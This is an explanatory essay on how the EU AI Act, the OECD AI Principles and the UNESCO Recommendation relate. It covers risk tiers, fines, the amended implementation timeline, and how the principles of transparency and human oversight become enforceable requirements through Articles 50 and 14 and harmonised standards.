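# Can the EU AI Act and voluntary AI principles be reconciled in practice? How moral principles become enforceable standards

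## What are the EU AI Act and the OECD and UNESCO principles, and whom do they bind?

The EU AI Act is a European Union law that sets duties for the companies and public bodies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Regulators can fine organisations that breach these duties. The OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence are voluntary international agreements in which governments declared the values that AI should respect, including fairness, transparency and human oversight. Neither provides for fines. An organisation in Europe often has reason to consider all three texts. For instance, a firm that sells recruitment software in France has legal duties under the Act and operates in a country whose government has endorsed both voluntary texts.

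A firm reconciles the Act with a voluntary framework if one set of decisions satisfies both without making either meaningless. A *principle* is a general statement of a value, such as fairness or transparency, that doesn't include a test for whether it has been met. A *value statement* is any published text in which a body or company sets out the values that will guide its AI work. *Soft law* covers texts that record agreed norms but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. *Specification* means narrowing a principle until it is clear who must do what and when, what test they must meet, and what happens if they fail.

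The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations for AI, whereas the EU chose binding rules.

### Two voluntary texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum of 38 countries, most of them wealthy, including the United States, Japan and the larger EU members. Its ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and it grew out of the work of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities. The first half contains the five statements that people usually mean by "the OECD AI Principles":

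1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those whom an output harms should have the information they need to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety, including the means to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves.
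5. Accountability, which includes keeping records of data and decisions and managing risk throughout a system's life.

The second half recommends that governments invest in research, foster an inclusive AI ecosystem, shape an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. The OECD Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and strengthened those on safety.

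States that sign up to the OECD Principles are called "adherents", and they need not be OECD members. Forty-two countries originally adopted the Principles (AIhub, 2019). By the second revision, OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. The EU has therefore made a political commitment to the Principles as well as legislating the AI Act.

The force of that commitment depends on the type of instrument. The OECD can adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, but for AI it chose a Recommendation. It describes Recommendations as "not legally binding", but they express a political commitment, and adherents are expected to "do their best to implement them". The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must review and report on implementation within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. Its 2024 review concluded that adherents were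 implementing the text and that it remained fully relevant. Because the committee had itself proposed the Recommendation, its conclusion is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) has a much wider membership, and its text is broader too. Around 300 participants, representing 102 member states among others, negotiated the draft in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The General Conference adopted the result, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 23 November 2021, and the official edition followed the next year. It has two layers of values. The upper layer consists of four:

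- human rights and human dignity
- a flourishing environment and ecosystems
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Under its values, the UNESCO Recommendation sets out ten principles. AI should be proportionate to its aim and do no harm. It should be safe and secure, fair, and sustainable, and it should protect privacy and personal data. Humans should oversee AI and keep ultimate responsibility for it, systems should be transparent and explainable, and those who build and use them should be accountable. The last two principles are public awareness and literacy, and governance in which many stakeholders take part. The Recommendation then covers eleven areas of policy action, including ethical impact assessment, gender, culture, education and health.

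UNESCO's text also has a wider scope than the OECD's. UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology, and it counted research, financing, trade and dismantling as parts of an AI system's life cycle. The wider scope gives the text no more legal force. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". UNESCO addresses it to states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, and offers companies "ethical guidance".

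All 193 states that belonged to UNESCO at the time adopted the Recommendation, according to UNESCO. The United States was not among them because it had left in 2018, and it followed the 2021 drafting only as an observer. It rejoined two years before July 2025, according to The Republic's *US says it's leaving UN cultural agency UNESCO again*. In July 2025, when UNESCO had 194 members (Michigan Public, 2025), the United States gave notice that it would leave again. It remains a full member until its departure takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The departure will change little in law, because the Recommendation never obliged members to do anything. The United States will lose a political tie to the Recommendation but, as an OECD member, keep its tie to the OECD principles.

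No company can be fined under the OECD or UNESCO principles. Both are addressed mainly to governments, whose commitment to them is only political. The OECD calls on all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, to implement its principles "according to their respective roles", but ignoring that call is not an offence. Neither organisation has inspectors who could examine a product or a tribunal that could punish its maker. A company can face penalties or lose business for breaching one of these principles only once a national law, a contract or a technical standard includes it.

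### The AI Act

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. An EU regulation is directly binding in every member state, without the need for national laws to implement it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended this year.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same way as the OECD. In both definitions, a machine-based system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, text or decisions, that can affect the physical or virtual world. The OECD Council adopted that wording in November 2023, seven months before the EU legislators signed the Act. A system that counts as AI under one text will almost always count under the other, which is convenient for anyone who must work with both.

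Most duties fall on two kinds of actor:

- A **provider** develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free of charge.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system in a professional capacity.

A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both. Importers, distributors and some product manufacturers also have duties.

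The EU AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that put a system or model on the EU market, and to providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use the system's output. It excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems that exist solely for scientific research, and private individuals' non-professional use. It also does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. UNESCO's text does not exclude research or testing before market release.

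The *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Commission says most systems pose limited or no risk.

**Prohibited practices** occupy the top level. There are nine:

1. harmful manipulation and deception
2. harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
3. social scoring
4. predicting that an individual will commit a crime
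5. untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
6. emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
7. biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
8. real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement
9. generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

The short names of several entries leave out conditions and exceptions in the underlying articles. For example, the ninth entry applies to a provider whose system was not meant to produce such images, but only if that outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and reasonable safeguards are missing.

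**High-risk systems** carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring or remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU product law already regulates, or a safety component of one, as in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before marketing the system, they must complete a *conformity assessment*, in which the provider or an outside body checks that the system meets these requirements. The Act states the requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if its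 provider concludes that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

**Transparency duties** cover systems that might deceive people. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, deepfakes need a visible label, and AI-generated content must carry marks that a machine can detect.

**General-purpose AI models**, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots, have their own rules outside the four levels. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic ones: providers must document certain information for authorities and for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address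 risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence and loss of control. A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to show that they comply.

Fines rise with the seriousness of the breach. Prohibited practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. Breaches of the transparency duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), and the same limits apply to the high-risk rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports these limits for general-purpose models too.

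The maximum fine is generally the higher of the two amounts, but for small and medium-sized enterprises it is the lower. In both tiers, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million (€35 million ÷ 0.07 and €15 million ÷ 0.03). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €700 million for a prohibited practice and €300 million for a transparency breach. Authorities can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a system.

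The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else, so how strictly the Act is enforced for a hiring tool or a credit score will depend a good deal on which country's authority is responsible, and on its staff and budget.

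### From the 2019 Ethics Guidelines to the Act

The EU also started with soft law. In 2019 a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. People should be able to oversee AI systems and make their own informed decisions about them. The systems should be safe and technically robust, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly and without discrimination, and benefit society and the environment. Someone should also be accountable for them. Nearly all of this also appears in the OECD and UNESCO lists under slightly different headings. The binding and voluntary texts therefore mostly agree on which values matter.

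The Act refers to the Guidelines in its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties by themselves. Under Recital 7, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 7*, legislators should take the Guidelines into account in the common rules for high-risk systems. Recital 27, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, renames the expert group's requirements "seven non-binding ethical principles". The new label is more accurate, since none of the seven comes with a test, and it reserves the word "requirement" for the parts of the Act that a regulator can enforce. Under Recital 27, developers should translate the principles into the design and use of AI models "when possible", and the principles should "in any case" serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

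Some of the seven nonetheless became law, though unevenly. Human oversight has its own article (Article 14), and robustness shares one with accuracy and cybersecurity (Article 15). Transparency has two articles, covering what providers tell deployers (Article 13) and what people are told about chatbots and synthetic content (Article 50). Accountability is spread over duties to keep records and run a quality management system. Fairness is harder to find. It enters mainly through Article 10, on data quality and bias detection, and Recital 27 refers to avoiding discriminatory impacts and "unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". On that wording, a bias that many people would call unfair but that no law forbids gets little attention. Societal and environmental well-being has the weakest counterpart, because Article 95 leaves it largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

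### Which duties apply now

The Act applies in stages, and legislators changed the schedule in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the new dates. Two further deadlines concern products already on the market. *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives the deadline for older general-purpose models, and the amending regulation gives the one for public authorities.

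| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; AI Office powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; machine-readable marks for generative systems marketed before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Full compliance for general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 |
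| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In early December 2026, the first four rows are in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, set the next two high-risk dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives its adoption date as 29 June 2026, while the law's title bears the date 8 July. The text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, shows that Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council of national governments decided on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed on 8 July. It was published on 24 July and took effect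 on 27 July.

That was six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply. The Omnibus delayed them by sixteen months, and the rules for AI in regulated products by twelve. The legislators explained in the preamble that technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that were to supervise the rules. Without these, providers would have had to meet general requirements with little guidance on how to do so. The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The legislators maintained that their simplifications would not reduce protection. For the high-risk requirements, this is easier to accept about the content, most of which survived, than about the timing.

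Because of the delay, the Act's requirements on bias and human oversight in hiring will not bind the recruitment firm in France for another year, and until then it can choose whether to prepare for them. Other parts of the Act already apply. The firm may not sell a tool that reads applicants' emotions in a video interview, except for medical or safety reasons, and it must tell people when they are talking to its chatbot. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to it as they did before the Act.

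Some products may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. These apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the EU's amended text, if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A provider that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

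## Why can a moral principle not be enforced as it stands?

The OECD and UNESCO principles would not become enforceable if a legislature simply attached the AI Act's fines to them. A sentence such as "AI should be fair" leaves five things open, and someone has to settle them before a court can find a company in breach. For the recruitment firm in France and its CV-sorting tool, they are:

1. A duty-bearer. If the tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the principle of accountability doesn't settle whether the firm that built it or the employer that used it must answer for the mistake.
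2. An agreed meaning. One employer may call the tool fair if it shortlists men and women at the same rate, another if it ignores sex altogether.
3. An order of priority. To check the tool for ethnic bias, the firm needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and the principle of privacy is a reason not to ask.
4. A test. A rejected applicant might receive two lines of explanation or twenty pages. The principle of explainability gives no way to tell whether either is enough.
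5. A sanction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, can expel a programmer who breaks its code of ethics. The programmer can usually go on working, because few countries require a licence, as the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out.

### How much the guidelines agreed

Organisations can endorse the same principles without agreeing on any of these points. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how far the agreement went. The three researchers, at ETH Zurich, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. They found 27 through web pages that list such documents, 28 through Google searches and 17 by following up references, and they added 12 newer ones while monitoring the field until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant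 passages, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles. Five of these appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, inclusion, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
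| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

No principle appeared in all 84. Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in only 6.

The counts overstate the agreement, because each label covers very different practical demands. Among the 73 documents counted under transparency, some asked for disclosure of source code, while others asked for information about data use, the system's limitations or the mere fact that AI was in use. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents diverged on what the principles mean, why they matter, to whom and what they apply, and how to put them into practice. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it variously named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some recommendations were also in tension. For example, larger and more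 diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to combine with giving people more control over their data.

The sample leans towards the United States, which produced 20 of the documents, and the United Kingdom, which produced 14. African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations. The researchers read documents in five European languages, so they may have missed documents in other languages. A wider search would probably have found more disagreement.

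### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy and act justly. Those principles have influenced doctors and hospitals, but Mittelstadt argued that similar lists won't necessarily influence software companies. In his account, medical principles work because of the profession and institutions around them, and AI development differs from medicine in four ways.

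Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a *fiduciary duty* to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient, since the people who build, buy and are subject to a recruitment tool may all want different things from it. A private company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to more exact obligations. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable record of what a good developer does. The codes of the ACM and the engineers' association IEEE are short and theoretical by comparison.

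The third difference is that medicine has established methods for applying its principles. A hospital doctor seldom reasons directly from "do good", because ethics committees, hospital policies and earlier cases have already turned the principle into more usable guidance. Researchers have devised ways to bring values into software design, but at the time of Mittelstadt's paper these had been tried mainly in universities. Consulting the people affected and resolving their disagreements also costs money, which gives companies a reason not to do it.

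A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but in 2019 AI developers faced nothing similar outside areas such as data protection. Mittelstadt drew on research in other occupations, which found that codes of ethics had little effect unless an organisation enforced its code and made it part of its culture.

Mittelstadt's comparison is somewhat generous to medicine, as he partly acknowledges. The American Medical Association's code of ethics was 85 years old when the Tuskegee study began in 1932. That supports his claim that principles need enforcement, but it also suggests that a long professional history matters less than he implies.

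Mittelstadt's point about legal accountability has since weakened somewhat. He thought stronger mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, but the AI Act entered into force within five years. It provides for inspections and fines, although it doesn't require developers to hold a licence, as he had proposed for high-risk AI, or give them a duty of loyalty like a doctor's. He had also accepted that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. The EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines did feed into the Act, so they were a partial success by his own measure.

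### Ethics washing

A harsher criticism is that some organisations publish principles because nobody can enforce them. *Ethics washing* means professing moral values without letting them affect product decisions, often in the hope of avoiding regulation. Mittelstadt observes that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, and can improve its reputation at once. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, according to *Times Higher Education*.

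Metzinger made the same charge against the EU's Ethics Guidelines, which he had helped to write as one of 52 members of the expert group. In slides for a European Parliament panel, Metzinger (2019) complained that the text was "strongly industry-dominated" and no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines", or uses of AI that should never be allowed. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Ursula Pachl, who represented consumers in the group, said that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google and Microsoft, had got the term removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so the public account of the dispute comes mainly from the side that lost it. But Metzinger did not dismiss the Guidelines entirely. In an article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise of which he was not proud, but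 also the best text on the subject in the world.

It is easier to show that a company's products don't match its principles than to show that it published the principles to prevent legislation. The industry was also divided. According to *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024), ten European and American companies formally supported legislation on high-risk AI. The Guidelines did not prevent a binding law in Europe, if anyone hoped they would. The Act even sets its own red lines by prohibiting certain practices, although it excludes military AI entirely. The years spent on voluntary guidelines may still have delayed the law or made it milder, but there is no way to observe what would have happened without them.

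Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, asked which problems could safely be "left to ethics" and which needed enforceable law. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti objected that this question treats law and ethics as incompatible alternatives. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* agrees with Bietti, arguing that law rests on moral ideas and that human rights belong to both law and ethics. Bietti's objection matters here because courts routinely enforce terms as vague as any in the OECD Principles.

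### Courts enforce vague terms

Anyone who drives a car or runs a shop owes other people "reasonable care", and no statute lists everything this requires. Judges work it out after an accident. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed one method, which is to compare the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

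B < P × L.

A precaution that costs €1,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a €500,000 loss passes easily, because it costs less than the expected loss of €5,000. Courts don't always reason this way, but the formula shows how a judge can supply a test that the original words lacked.

European courts do something similar when fundamental rights collide with other aims. They ask whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Lawyers call this *proportionality*. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a law that required telecoms companies to store records of their customers' communications for at least six months. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but declared the law invalid because it covered practically everyone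 and put too few limits on access to the records. The Court reached this binding decision without a fixed order of priority between "respect privacy" and "protect public security".

The legal economist Louis Kaplow explains why this is possible in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when they receive their content. Lawmakers give a *rule* its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 130 km/h. A *legal standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets its content afterwards, when a judge or official applies it to what someone did. (Legal standards are different from the technical standards that engineers write.) The police can act against a dangerous driver under either. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates this question of timing from how detailed a law is.

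The choice between the two is largely about cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers must study the problem in advance. A legal standard costs more to follow and apply, because people have to guess what a judge will later decide. In simplified form, if a rule costs an extra F to write and saves c each time someone has to apply it, it is the cheaper option once the number of decisions n is large enough that

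n × c > F.

If a rule costs €1 million more to draft than a standard but saves €200 per decision, it pays for itself after 5,000 decisions. Rules therefore suit questions that arise often and in similar form, such as whether a chatbot must identify itself. Standards suit rare or varied situations, where a rule written in advance would prohibit harmless conduct or allow harmful conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

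This is a good reply to part of Mittelstadt's argument. He stresses that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people will go on interpreting differently. A court with the authority to decide a case can do so without settling that disagreement. A judge can supply an agreed meaning, an order of priority and a test after the event. But the duty-bearer and the sanction must come first, because a judge can't act until some law or earlier judgment makes a particular person answerable and gives the court a remedy to impose. The OECD and UNESCO principles lack both, which is a bigger problem than their vagueness.

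Leaving judges to define a vague duty also works less well for AI than for car accidents. Someone hit by a car knows it, but an applicant rejected by a CV-sorting tool may never learn that software was involved, and so has no reason to sue. Courts can define a duty only through the cases that reach them. They have been interpreting "reasonable care" for generations, while there is still little case law on AI. For some years, a company under a bare legal duty to "be fair" would have little guidance on what that requires.

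### From "be transparent" to Article 50

Specification, the narrowing of a principle into an enforceable duty, settles more of these questions in advance. Mittelstadt describes it as moving from principles to intermediate norms and then to concrete requirements. Each step involves a new moral choice that needs its own justification, so people who agree on the principle may well reject the requirement.

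Transparency makes a fairly simple example. "Be transparent" can be narrowed to "people should know when they are dealing with a machine", and then to the duty in Article 50(1) of the AI Act. The Act fills all five gaps, four of them in Article 50 itself and the fifth, the sanction, in Article 99:

| What the principle lacks | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | The provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people |
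| Meaning | People must learn that they are interacting with an AI system |
| Priority | Criminal investigation can outweigh disclosure, if the law authorises the system for it |
| Test | A clear and distinguishable notice, at the latest at the first interaction, unless the AI is obvious |
| Sanction | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Article 99) |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add examples of disclosures that comply and disclosures that don't. A chatbot can open with "You are interacting with an AI system". It is not enough to mention AI only in the terms and conditions, to call the chatbot an "assistant", or to say somewhere on the website that its services use AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier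 settings, such as financial advice, services for children, and AI companions that users may become attached to.

Even this duty contains a legal standard in Kaplow's sense. The provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The phrase comes from EU consumer law, so courts already have some experience with it. In its guidelines, the European Commission reads this exception narrowly and wants "almost no doubt" to remain. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't. The Commission also says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying for someone, must disclose on whose behalf they act, although Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines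 are not binding, and the Court of Justice may eventually read the article differently.

With a specific rule, a provider can find out before launch what it has to do, and an inspector can often check a chatbot by opening it and reading the first message. People who believe a provider has broken the rule can complain to the authority without showing how the system works inside. The duty also applies to free and open-source systems, so a developer cannot avoid it by giving the product away.

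However, much of the original principle is lost when it becomes a rule. The OECD's transparency principle includes giving people harmed by an AI output the information they need to challenge it. A job applicant who reads "You are chatting with an AI" doesn't learn how the system will rate their answers, what data it uses or how to contest the result. Other articles of the Act cover some of this for high-risk systems, but those rules won't apply to hiring until December 2027, and most customer-service chatbots fall outside them.

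The rule's boundary is also a little arbitrary. Article 50(1) requires no notice when an employee properly reviews an AI-written reply and sends it to a customer, but if the system sends the same words itself, the provider must ensure that the customer knows they are dealing with an AI system. The reason for the difference is that in the first case a person has checked the message and can answer for it, but that doesn't inform a customer who cares who wrote it.

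A notice also doesn't guarantee that people will take it in. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that appear too often. The Act's stated purpose for the notice is to help people judge how far to trust a system, but a provider can comply with Article 50(1) and still leave users with little idea whether the chatbot's answers are any good.

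## How does the AI Act turn a value into a requirement that a system can fail?

The chatbot notice in Article 50(1) is unusually easy to enforce because the Act itself contains the test. For high-risk systems, the Act mostly states the required result and leaves the test to others. For example, the OECD and UNESCO texts both recommend human oversight, and Article 14 of the Act makes it compulsory. But none of the three specifies how long a recruiter should spend on a CV that the software has rejected, or how many of the software's mistakes a recruiter may miss.

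Ten steps lead from the value to a fine. The last column gives the position for human oversight in late October 2026.

| Step | Who acts | Resulting document | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental right | EU institutions | Charter of Fundamental Rights | Binding since 2009 |
| 2. Essential requirement | Parliament and Council | AI Act | Article 14, from December 2027 for hiring |
| 3. Standardisation request | Commission | Request M/613 | Sent |
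| 4. Drafting | CEN-CENELEC committee JTC 21 | European standard | Draft prEN 18229-3 |
| 5. Review | Commission | Assessment of the standard | Not yet |
| 6. Reference | Commission | Decision in the Official Journal | Not yet |
| 7. Presumption of conformity | Nobody; it follows from step 6 | None | Not yet |
| 8. Conformity assessment | Provider or outside body | Declaration of conformity | Not yet compulsory |
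| 9. Market surveillance | National authority | Order to correct, withdraw or recall | From December 2027 for hiring |
| 10. Penalty | National authority or court | Decision imposing a fine | From December 2027 for hiring |

The EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way. It calls the results that a product must achieve by law *essential requirements*.

### From a right to Article 14

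Human oversight protects rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as human dignity, data protection and freedom from discrimination, although the Charter contains no right to oversight itself. If a CV-sorting tool rejects a woman because she took maternity leave, a recruiter who notices and reverses the decision protects her right to equal treatment. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, but it mainly binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law. She could therefore seldom rely on it alone against a software company, whereas the AI Act gives the company duties of its own.

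Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. Article 17 concerns the company rather than any single product. It requires the provider to run a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for making sure that its systems comply with the Act.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

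- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The provider builds these measures into the product where that is technically feasible, or tells the deployer which measures to take. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This requirement is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and an inspector can check compliance from the records. The rest of Article 14 is closer to a legal standard.

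Some products would fail Article 14 on any reading. If a hiring tool deletes rejected applications before a recruiter sees them, nobody can reverse a rejection. A tool that lists every rejection beside an "undo" button is a harder case, because recruiters may scroll past hundreds of names without reading them. Decision 768/2008, the European Union's template for product laws, says that essential requirements should be precise enough to create binding obligations. Article 14 is precise enough for the first tool, but an inspector would want a more exact test for the second.

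### Who writes the test

The Commission must send a *standardisation request* before it can give a standard legal effect, even if the standard already exists. The request is a precondition for listing a standard in the Official Journal, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Training on the Annex Z to the Annex III Organizations* (2025). For high-risk AI, the Commission sent one in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

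Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its experts agree on a draft, which carries the prefix "prEN". The national bodies then put the draft out for public comment and vote on it, a stage called the *enquiry*. JTC 21 revises the text, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote. If the standard passes, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

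Human oversight used to share a draft with logging and transparency but now has its own, prEN 18229-3, from a JTC 21 working group on "foundational and societal aspects". Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), published the draft in August 2026, priced from €105.20, and took comments until 7 October. The draft contains "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, and isn't specific to any sector. The recruitment firm will therefore have to work out how it applies to CVs. Whether a technical committee should make such choices is disputed.

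### What the presumption of conformity does

Once CEN and CENELEC have approved a standard, the Commission reviews it. The reviewers need a table, usually in an annex labelled ZA or ZZ, that matches each clause of the standard to the legal requirement it covers. If the review is positive, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, according to its reply to the European Ombudsman. Under Decision 768/2008, member states and the Commission can object to a standard that doesn't entirely satisfy the law.

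Publication turns the text into a *harmonised standard*. Under the *presumption of conformity*, authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Suppose the final oversight standard requires providers to test their interface on real users. A provider who ran the test properly could answer an inspector with the test report. The inspector would then have to show that the provider had applied the standard badly, or that the standard itself fell short of Article 14.

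The presumption extends only to the clauses in the table, and it ends if the Commission removes the standard's reference from the Official Journal. The standard is voluntary, so a provider can meet Article 14 in another way, but it must then prove compliance without the presumption.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission had not asked for any as of October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

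### EN 18286, the first standard in the Official Journal

One standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, has got this far. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Adam Leon Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *EN 18286*, 2026). The standard was adopted on 12 July, and its reference was published in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

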